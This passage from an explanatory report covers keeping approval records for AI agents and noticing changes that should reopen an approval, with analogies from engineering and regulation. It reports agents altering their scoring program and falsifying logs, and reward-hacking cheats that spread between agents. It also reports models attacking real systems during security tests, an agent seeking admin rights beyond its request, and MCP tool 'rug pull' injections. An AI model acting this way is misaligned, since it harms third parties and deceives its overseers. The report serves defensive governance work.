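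Torrance suggests adding a way to confirm each condition, so that a later reader can check it without tracking down the author. If the refund company had kept such a record from the start, it might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry at approval | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Refund consumers for late, lost or damaged parcels | Read a sample of refund reasons |
| Model and version | The vendor's exact version number, plus a dated copy of the agent's instructions | Compare with the version number in the logs |
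| Tools and their definitions | Order search, courier messages, customer email and refunds, with a saved copy of each tool's description | Compare the live descriptions with the saved ones |
| Credentials | The agent's own account, which can read orders and issue refunds but can't change bank details | Look up the account in the payment system |
| Users | Consumers only, about 2,000 refunds a month | Monthly count by customer type |
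| Data | Orders, courier tracking and customers' messages, which may contain false claims or hidden instructions | List of connected systems |
| Number of agents | One, with no sub-agents | Count of active accounts |
| Approval limits | $100 per refund and $10,000 a day in total | Try a test refund of $101, and another once the daily total is used up |
| Checking rate | A random 10%, by the next working day | Count of completed checks |
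| Worst credible harm | $40,000, from a fraud that runs over a weekend | Recalculate if a limit or the checking schedule changes |
| Safeguards | The refund tool enforces both limits; support staff can switch the agent off. The $100 cap assumes 10% checks | Test the limits and the off switch |
| Owner | Head of customer support | Staff directory |
| Triggers | Any change to an entry above, or an error rate over 2% in a month | Alerts from the systems concerned |
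| Expiry | Six months after approval | Date in the refund tool |

The purpose comes first because a permission can outlast it. Ariane 5 didn't need the function that failed after lift-off. Engineers had kept it because it worked well on Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown. If the refund company later moved all parcel claims to its courier, a reviewer could see from the stated purpose that the agent no longer needed to pay anyone.

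Tools and credentials need separate entries because a credential can give access to more than the tools use. If the refund tool only issues refunds but logs in with a finance manager's password, anyone who gets around the tool can do whatever that manager can. The saved descriptions help catch cases where a provider changes what a tool does but keeps its name.

The worst credible harm is the largest loss from a failure that could plausibly happen. For the refund agent, that loss might come from a fraudster who discovers a story the agent always believes. Staff check refunds only on working days, so a fraud that began on Friday could continue until someone stopped it on Monday. With refunds limited to a total of $10,000 a day, the company could lose $40,000 over those four days. Without the limit, the loss would depend on how many claims the fraudster could file. After working this out, the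 company may decide to start checking refunds at weekends before it approves the agent's permission.

The most useful line may be the one that ties the $100 cap to the 10% check. A manager who proposed raising the cap to $1,000 or checking only 2% could read that line and know to ask about the sample, without having to find someone from the team that made the original decision.

People are more likely to see such a note if it is close to the setting it concerns. Feng and colleagues propose storing an autonomy certificate with the agent's metadata, where developers and other agents could retrieve it. The refund company could link to the record from the screen where staff change the cap.

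The evidence in the last column should come from the systems that enforce each condition, never from the agent's own account. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in July 2026, agents under evaluation altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Even an honest agent may be wrong about which version it is or what its credentials allow.

A company won't be able to fill in some entries, especially for agents it buys. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 kinds of public information about each of 30 prominent agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the agents. A large customer may learn more under contract. Where a company can't find the information, it should write "unknown", so the approver knows that the limits have to rest on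 the company's own tests or on safeguards that work whichever model is running.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Companies that want a ready-made format could start with the Security Autonomy Matrix, which Lenny Zeltser published in 2026 for cybersecurity leaders. It is a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. A row might cover isolating infected computers or cleaning up old firewall rules. Zeltser suggests that other departments use the same columns.

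The matrix gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action. At level 0, a person does all the work. At level 1, the AI recommends or drafts, and a person acts. At level 2, the AI acts once a person has approved the specific action. At level 3, it acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions. At level 4, it acts alone and a person reviews the results afterwards. The refund agent's levels might be:

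| Kind of action | What it covers | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Looking up data | Level 4 for orders and tracking |
| Write | Changing something that the agent can put back by itself | Level 4 for labels on orders |
| Send | Communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the agent | Level 3, standard messages only |
| Spend | Committing money or other resources | Level 3, up to $100 per refund |
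| Delete | Destroying something that only a saved copy or a rebuild could restore | Level 0 for customer records |

Disconnecting a computer from the network is a Write, because the agent can reconnect it. Purging a mailbox is a Delete even if the company keeps a copy in quarantine. Zeltser reasons that the quarantine might be misconfigured, or the copy might have expired by the time someone needs it. An action that combines two kinds gets the lower of their levels. For example, if the refund company required approval for every email, a refund that automatically emailed the customer would need approval too, however small the amount.

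Each row records five decisions: the agent's autonomy levels; the person who answers for its actions; the point at which someone can approve, override or reverse them; the remaining risk and the safeguard that limits it; and the events and expiry date that trigger a review. Setting several autonomy levels is better than using a single label such as "semi-autonomous" because a company can give an agent free access to order data without also letting it send or spend freely.

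But the matrix records decisions better than the facts behind them. Zeltser advises leaders to reconsider an agent's autonomy after a significant change of model, yet the matrix has no column for the model in use when they granted that autonomy. It also has none for tool definitions, credentials, users, data or the number of agents. It does have a place for the checking rate when people review actions only afterwards. A careful owner could fit the other facts into the column for risks and safeguards, but the format doesn't prompt for them. The 2012 variance had a similar gap. It set out what workers could do but left out one of the conditions that made it safe. A company could use the matrix as a summary and attach a fuller record to each row.

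The format is also new, and Zeltser gives no results from organisations that have used it. The values in his sample rows are invented.

### What records cost and which agents can go without

Suppose a company has 200 agents and a full record takes half a day to write. Writing records for all of them would take 100 working days, not counting updates. If only 20 of the agents can spend money, contact outsiders or make changes that are hard to reverse, writing records for those would take ten days. That seems reasonable for agents like the refund agent, which could lose $40,000 in a weekend.

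Long records also make information harder to find. The Ariane 5 project partners had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the volume of documentation had hidden this from outside reviewers. For most agents, a page or two should be enough, with test results and tool descriptions attached.

An out-of-date record can be worse than none, because it reassures people, as the old variance did at Torrance. Software can reduce this risk by filling in the model version, tools, credentials and number of agents from the live systems. It should also save a dated copy at each approval, so that reviewers can compare the current settings with the approved ones. People then need to write only the entries that require judgement, such as the purpose, the worst credible harm and the reasons for each limit. Agents with the same model, tools and access can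 share one record if it states how many there are.

Many agents don't need a full record. An agent can do little harm by itself if it only drafts letters for a person to check and send, searches public documents, or writes code on a disposable machine with no passwords or network access. A programmer who approves a harmless command for an afternoon shouldn't have to fill in a form either. But a read-only agent may still need a full record, because one that can read every customer's file may reveal one person's details to another in its answers.

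Exemptions also rest on facts that can change. The drafting agent is low-risk only until somebody connects it to the email system, so the company's register should still list the agent's owner and purpose, an expiry date, and the reason for the exemption, such as "cannot send". Anyone who later wants to let the agent send email will then see that it needs a full record first.

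## Which changes should reopen an approval and how to notice them

An approval record is useful only if somebody rereads it when one of its entries stops being true. A company therefore needs triggers, the events, measurements or dates that reopen an approval, and each trigger needs a signal that reaches someone. For the refund agent, the list might look like this:

| Change | What it undermines | Signal |
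|---|---|---|
| New or updated model, or new instructions | Tests of the old version | Version number in the logs; a weekly run of saved test cases |
| New tool, or a changed definition | The assessment of what the agent can do | Comparison of live tools with saved definitions; repeated test calls |
| New users, data or business rules | The estimate of what a normal case looks like | Counts by customer type; list of connected sources; notice from whoever changes the refund policy |
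| New environment | Beliefs about what the agent can reach | Connection tests from inside; network logs |
| More agents working together | Tests of one agent alone | Count of active accounts; list of shared files and message channels |
| Different checker | The estimate of how many mistakes get caught | Approval mode in each session's log; count of completed checks |
| Incident or near miss | The estimate of how often things go wrong, and how badly | Blocked actions, reversed payments, complaints, other companies' disclosures |
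| Abnormal situation | Everything tested under normal conditions | Inputs or volumes outside set limits |

A reorganisation can also reopen an approval. Giving approvals an expiry date helps catch changes that none of these signals reveals. Many signals will be trivial, so somebody has to screen them before ordering a full review.

### A new or silently updated model

Two versions of a model can behave very differently with the same permissions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results from a simulated security exercise that had no solution within its stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The models said they believed, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. But the gap is large enough that reviewers can't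 assume limits based on one version will suit another.

In this case, upgrading would have made an agent safer. An agent can also become less safe when a company's software falls back to an older model because the new one is unavailable. The newer model's limits may be too loose for the older one, so a fallback model needs its own approval.

Customers can't rely on the vendor's tests to catch bad behavior. Anthropic admits that its checks before release missed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

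Changing vendors can make an even bigger difference. A company called Trajectory Labs tested coding agents against 72 prompt injections, instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads, and tried each one ten times. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic paid for the test and published it, and the two products differ in more than their models. Even so, a company that moved an agent from one to the other and kept "full access" would be taking a different risk under the same setting.

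A company knows about a switch it plans itself, but silent updates by the vendor are harder to notice. Customers can often call a model by a general name, which points to the current version, or by an exact version number. With the general name, the vendor can replace the model without any change to the customer's software. The first defence is to use the exact version number and set an alert for any other version number in the logs.

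A vendor may also change the filters or software around a model without changing its version number. The refund company could therefore save 300 realistic claims with known answers and run them through the agent every week. If the model wrongly paid six of them when it was approved and wrongly pays 21 in a later week, something has probably changed. A rise from six to nine could easily be chance, so the test only catches large changes. The company should also run it after rewriting the agent's instructions.

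### Tools that change after approval

A new tool is fairly easy to notice because it appears in the agent's tool list, but a change to an existing tool is harder to spot. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's software, called the client, requests a list of them and passes each tool's description to the model. The model uses that description to decide when and how to call the tool, and whoever runs the server can rewrite it at any time. The MCP specification explicitly allows the list of tools to change, and a server can declare whether it will notify clients when the list changes.

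Microsoft describes how an attacker could exploit this in a finance department. The team connects its agent to an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details, and a manager approves the server. Later, a developer updates the server. The tool's name and the summary users see stay the same, but the description now includes an instruction to attach a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices to the agent's request, supposedly to help detect fraud. If the client doesn't require a new approval, the instruction takes effect immediately. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary to the attacker, and the analyst sees a normal answer. At every step, the agent uses access the company gave it. The scenario is an illustration, though Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026.

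Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) explains that clients typically recognise an approved tool by its name or version and don't fetch its full definition again to check for changes. A provider can therefore keep the name "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" while adding a function that searches the user's documents for financial information. According to *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats, clients still didn't alert users when a definition changed.

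To catch later changes to a tool's definition, a company can store a hash of the tool's description and input format in the approval record when it approves the tool. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text, and changing even one character changes the hash. Before the agent uses the tool again, software fetches the current definition and recalculates the hash. If the hashes differ, the software blocks the tool until a person has compared the old and new texts. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced an early scanner that uses hashes to detect changed tool descriptions. Microsoft recommends reviewing such changes as carefully as changes to the agent's own instructions, since the model reads both.

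Ordinary changes are much more common than attacks. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% (about one in six of all servers) had at some point changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved their remote address to a different host. He believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A scan of 14,353 servers' code found no openly malicious tool descriptions, although it could have missed disguised ones.

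The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so Kraishan's figures cover only what servers advertise about themselves. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that in the latest versions of servers, 32.5% of the original tools had changed and another 22.1% had been removed.

Watching only the servers that change often can miss most of the servers that change next. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this approach on 89 days of registry data. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. Yet rechecking the 5% with the most past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because most of those had no history of changing. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and sweeping the whole catalogue periodically. A company with a handful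 of tools can compare every hash every time.

Hashing can miss a change, though, because a tool can behave differently under the same description. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports two releases of one server whose effects differed while the relevant descriptions matched. It also reports a change that a hash would have caught, because the descriptions differed too, in the server for GitHub, which stores software code. If an agent asks version 1.4 of that server to create a repository and gives only a name, the repository is private. In version 1.3, the same request creates a public one, so a rollback could expose code that the agent meant to keep private.

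Pinning the version doesn't catch every change when the provider hosts the tool. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated the same calls for 77 days. Measured drift on the provider's side rose from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days, while the version pin showed no change. Repeated test calls can reveal such drift, but they also raise false alarms. One tool's answers changed only because the researchers' own computer had changed.

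The refund company could send a few test calls to its payment tool every day from a dummy account. Its agent should also state every important option instead of relying on defaults. In the GitHub case, a request that explicitly asked for a private repository meant the same thing in both versions.

### New users, data and business rules

When an agent's users change, the cases it handles can change too, even if the agent itself stays the same. The monthly count by customer type in the refund agent's record would show a shift from consumers to businesses, and an alert for any new type would make the shift easier to notice. Internal agents need a similar count of the departments or job roles that use them.

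A new data source can introduce new risks. In the Trajectory Labs test, prompt injections succeeded at different rates depending on whether the agent received text or worked through screenshots of a browser. An agent that starts reading suppliers' websites instead of a database may therefore be easier to hijack, even though its task is the same. The approval record should note which data sources outsiders can write to.

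If somebody makes a team's private repository public, every rule that lets an agent send code there should also come up for review, because what used to be a routine transfer would now leak the code. An allow rule that names only the command applies the same way whether the repository is private or public. Anthropic has changed Claude Code's automated check so that it looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends anything.

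Business rules also change. If the company shortens its refund window from 60 days to 30, the agent will keep paying claims made 45 days after purchase until somebody updates its instructions. Amazon Web Services' *Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* recommends mapping each agent to the business processes it serves and notifying the agent's owner when one of them changes. AWS reports no results from doing this, but the advice addresses a weakness of technical monitoring, which can't detect a policy change that exists only in a memo.

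Microsoft suggests catching unannounced changes by recording an agent's normal behaviour and setting alerts for departures from it, such as new destinations, extra information in its requests or unusual searches. This would help with gradual shifts, provided the company records that behaviour while the agent is working as intended.

### An environment that differs from the record

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran the tests without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released models. This was safe only if the models couldn't reach real systems. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but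 a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines online.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three exercises in which models attacked real systems. In the first, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded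 that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

At first, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that the internet was real. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped on its own continued its attack in most reruns.

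A company therefore can't rely on an agent to detect that it is in the wrong environment, or necessarily on software that reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested such a monitor on the Mythos 5 incident and found that the monitor would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

Network traffic is a more reliable signal. Before each exercise, someone could have tried to reach an outside address from every machine the model would use, and an alert could have stopped the run if any traffic left the test network. The problem went unnoticed for months, and Anthropic lists checks of all internet paths and live log monitoring among the measures that could have helped.

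These approvals were wrong from the start because the record didn't match reality. Ordinary businesses face the same risk when they move an agent between test and live systems. If the refund company keeps a test copy of its agent with a higher limit and no human checks, it should regularly confirm that the copy can't pay real money. It can do this by attempting a $1 refund from the test copy to a company-owned account, which should fail.

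### More agents working together

Companies often test one agent and then run several that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much difference this can make in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so the agent could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't finish the task was supposed to stop and explain why.

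When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' previous code and marked code that had passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents weren't randomly assigned to see a cheat in that experiment, so some of the gap may come from problems that were easier to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the file contained. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the study. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated without the example and 86% with it. With gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%.

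The 44% is much higher than the original 7%, even though the agents had seen no cheating in either case. A likely reason is an extra sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 lone agents given this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty file and no such sentence. So a small edit to an agent's instructions can matter as much as a new model.

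Cheating spread between agents even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one that the system had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

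The experiments may exaggerate the danger for ordinary work, because they offered no honest way to pass. The effect also depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But the results are strong evidence that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a group.

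Cheating has also spread without anyone planting it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the grading software, and its method spread through a library of successful solutions. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems less than an hour and a half after the experiment began. The agents had a tool for reporting issues, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

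When one agent delegates work to another, a task the user never requested can look fully authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second agent receives the assignment as if it came from the user. Claude Code's automated check therefore examines the work both when an agent hands it over and when the result comes back. Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Claude to break an attack into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other copies of Claude.

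The number of agents is an incomplete signal, because two agents that share a memory may influence each other more than 20 separate agents do. The approval record should also list the files, messages and memory that agents share. That list can still be wrong. For example, METR (2026) investigated agents at OpenAI that found an unsanctioned message board in July and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Unexpected traffic between agents or a sudden run of identical solutions should reopen an approval.

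Suppose the refund company adds a second agent and gives both agents a shared file of past decisions. If one learns to mark claims "damaged" because checkers rarely question those, the other can copy it. Before connecting the agents, the company should test them together with a file that includes a few bad decisions that checkers accepted.

### A change in who or what checks the actions

In August 2026, Claude Code changed its default to auto mode, which could give a team a very different arrangement even if its model, tools and tasks stayed the same. In auto mode, the agent can edit files in its project without asking. A second AI model, the classifier, checks riskier actions such as shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row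 or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

In auto mode, Claude Code applies allow rules before the classifier sees an action, so it suspends the broadest rules and keeps narrow ones in force. A rule allowing any Python program, for example, would let the commands most capable of causing damage run unchecked. Anthropic concedes that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete, so teams should review their remaining rules themselves.

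On average, the new check may well be better than a tired person. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. A team that relied on a person to catch such misunderstandings would need to reconsider its approval.

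Updates to an automated checker count as changes too. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it. On a fresh set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. The update is an improvement overall, but a company whose main risk falls in that 2% would be worse off.

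The vendor's announcements help administrators notice changes but can leave little time to respond. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Administrators can set the default for their whole organisation so that it doesn't change unexpectedly. They should still check which mode sessions use, because users may be able to switch modes.

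The company should track how often human checkers reject something, as well as how many checks they complete. If the refund team normally rejects 1% of the payments it checks and then rejects none for three months, the agent may have improved, or the team may have stopped checking carefully. Adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the sample would help show which.

### Incidents and near misses

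In December 2025, a 13-hour AWS outage affected Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment". In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees told the newspaper that the company treated AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, though they normally would have.

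Amazon disputes that account. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the outage "user error, not AI error" and said the involvement of AI was a coincidence. Kiro asks before acting by default, but Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that AI had caused a second outage.

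A senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, argues that Amazon chose to give an agent a human operator's permissions in a system that relied on colleagues to question each other. Gizmodo points out that an AI agent made the error, though it accepts that a person could have made the same one.

The public evidence doesn't show how much Kiro was to blame, because the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and Amazon hasn't published its internal report. But even by Amazon's account, someone's permissions were broader than the company expected, and an agent could use them. That alone is reason to review every agent that inherits an employee's access. Amazon says it has since added "numerous safeguards", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

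Near misses provide the same information as incidents, with less harm. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control before the classifier stopped it. A reviewer should still ask whether the agent's credentials would have allowed this, because the next attempt might get past the classifier. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, so reviewing every blocked action in depth would be impractical. The company could start with the ones that would have done the most harm.

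A warning can also come from another company. Anthropic began searching its own tests for break-ins two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the incidents, and Anthropic hadn't yet managed to reach the third. If Anthropic had waited for a complaint, it might have learned of the incidents much later or not at all.

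### Abnormal situations

Sometimes every component stays the same, but the conditions around it no longer resemble those anyone tested. The CSB's 2001 safety bulletin *Management of Change* describes such a situation at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, where six workers died on 25 November 1998.

The refinery heated heavy oil and fed it into tall drums, where it turned into a coal-like solid called coke. Workers normally cooled a full drum with steam and then water before opening it. On 24 November, a storm cut the power when one drum was only about 7% full. The power came back after two hours, but steam production took another ten. By then, tarry oil had solidified in the pipes, and operators couldn't inject steam by the usual route.

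A similar interruption had happened in 1996. Workers cooled a partly filled drum with water, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended written procedures for partly filled drums, but nobody completed them.

The supervisor in 1998 knew about that near miss and told the night shift not to add water. The next morning, he and the operators felt the bottom of the drum, which was cool. Sensors on the outside read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. They decided it was safe to open after injecting some steam. But only the material near the walls had cooled. Deep inside, hot oil was still breaking down and building pressure. When workers lowered the bottom of the drum, hot vapour escaped and burst into flames.

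No engineers were at the meeting. According to the CSB, a heat calculation would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool safely. The group had taken precautions, including breathing equipment and a minimum number of people nearby, but these addressed toxic fumes and a spill of tar, not a fire.

The CSB concluded that management of change should cover abnormal situations and departures from standard operating conditions as well as new equipment. It advised companies to set clear limits for normal operation and train staff to recognise when conditions fall outside them. Managers should then bring together people with the right skills before anyone proceeds.

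The refund agent could face a similar problem if a storm closed the courier's depots and its tracking system stopped updating. Thousands of parcels would look lost, although most would arrive in a few days. The agent could pay out its full $10,000 daily total with no fault in its model or tools. The 10% check wouldn't necessarily help, because the staff use the same tracking data and would also think the parcels were lost. Like the sensors at Equilon, the check would be falsely reassuring because it measured the wrong thing.

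The company can limit when the agent may pay refunds alone. Refunds normally number about 67 a day, so the company might suspend automatic payments when claims pass 150 a day or the tracking data is more than three hours old. The staff at Equilon had time to call in an engineer, but a refund agent could spend its daily total while managers were still arranging a meeting. The software should therefore switch to asking a person before it pays, and the review can follow.

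## Telling a change that matters from one that does not

Suppose a company with 200 agents changes each one once a week, making 10,400 changes a year. If a full review takes half a day, reviewing every change would occupy about 24 people full-time. Screening every change for five minutes would take half of one person's time. If one change in 20 then went to a full review, those reviews would occupy just over one more person. But five minutes is only enough for a few questions, and if they are the wrong ones, a dangerous change will get through. The rules for US nuclear plants, the rules for European railways and the EU's AI Act each include a legal test for screening changes.

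### Nuclear plants and the "minimal" increase

*Changes, tests, and experiments*, a current rule in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), lets the operator of a nuclear plant change it without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change meets any of eight criteria. Engineers compare each proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. The rule covers procedures as well as equipment, including what the report assumes plant staff will do and how quickly.

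Under four of the criteria, the operator needs approval for a change that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or severity of accidents in the report, or of malfunctions of equipment important to safety. Another two criteria cover an accident of a new type and a malfunction with a new result. The operator also needs approval to alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, or to depart from the calculation methods behind the safety analysis. Without that last criterion, an operator could make a change look harmless by switching to a more generous calculation.

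The NRC treats screening as a separate step before the full evaluation. If a change meets none of the criteria, the operator writes down why and goes ahead, then sends the NRC a summary of all such changes at least every two years.

The word "minimal" entered the rule in a 1999 revision, when the NRC (1999) decided to allow small increases in risk without its approval. Its staff proposed treating an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit. A second ceiling could limit the increase further. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards replied that the 10% figure was not sufficiently justified and asked for more on how to manage incremental changes.

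The committee had reason to ask, because if each change uses up 10% of the remaining gap, seven minimal changes use up more than half of it. Under the rule, engineers treat each accepted change as part of the safety report when they assess the next one. This helps them assess the plant as it now is, but they also measure each increase from the level the last one reached. The ceilings limit how far the consequences can rise, but none of the eight criteria requires engineers to add up the increases since the plant was licensed.

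The nuclear criteria also depend on having the right kind of safety report. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the NRC warned in June 2026 that the criteria may not readily apply to newer plants whose licences rely more on estimates of how likely each failure is. An agent's approval rests mainly on measured error rates, so a company should adapt the criteria instead of copying them.

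### Railways and the sum of minor changes

The EU's railway rules put more weight on what would happen if the people judging a change were wrong. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), whoever proposes a change first considers whether it affects safety at all. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether it is "significant", based on six criteria:

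- **Consequence:** the worst credible result if the changed system fails, allowing for protections outside it.
- **Novelty:** whether the change is new to the industry, or only to the organisation making it.
- **Complexity:** how complicated the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether the organisation can watch the changed system throughout its life and step in.
- **Reversibility:** whether it can go back to the old system.
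- **Additionality:** what the change amounts to when combined with recent safety-related changes that nobody judged significant.

A significant change must go through a formal risk management process, and an independent body assesses the result. For other safety-related changes, the proposer keeps a written justification. Organisational changes count only if they could affect operations or maintenance. OSHA set a similar limit for chemical plants.

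The last criterion addresses the weakness in the nuclear rule because it requires a proposer to consider earlier changes when judging a new one. But the regulation gives the criteria no scores or weights and doesn't define "recent", so two competent engineers could reach different but justifiable answers.

### The AI Act and substantial modification

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets those requirements. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*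 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. An agent that refunds late parcels isn't high-risk under the Act, so the refund company could use this definition as a guide but wouldn't be bound by it.

The words "foresee or plan" give providers a good deal of control. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a provider can choose how broad to make the first assessment, which affects how many later changes will need a new one. Schnurr describes an imaginary retailer with a tool that ranks job applicants. Also using the tool to choose employees for promotion and adding video analysis would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the tool on the past year's applications, lowering the score needed for the shortlist, or replacing the underlying model would be one. Lowering the score resembles raising a refund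 cap, because both change the results without changing the code or the model.

*Article 96* requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the definition.

The Commission did publish guidelines in 2025 on the related question of when modifying a general-purpose model creates a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm article, explains that the threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, one extra sentence in the instructions seems to have made agents several times more likely to cheat, and adding a sentence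 takes almost no computing power.

The Act also handles accumulated changes poorly. The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined a substantial modification as "a modification or a series of modifications". The final Act refers only to "a change". Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether small updates have together become substantial, though these would add to the cost of compliance.

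A small change to one system can also make another system perform worse, even if nobody has changed the second one. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to watch for patients who deteriorate afterwards. The second system uses those estimates to set its alarms. The first system's vendor then retrains it on newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may now perform worse because the pattern of estimates it receives differs from the one it was tested on.

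### What each test would make of a model upgrade

Suppose the refund agent's vendor offers a new model that makes fewer mistakes on average. The tools, the $100 cap and the checks stay the same. The three tests, and the chemical industry's exemption for replacement in kind, would lead to different answers:

| Test | What decides the answer | Result for the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
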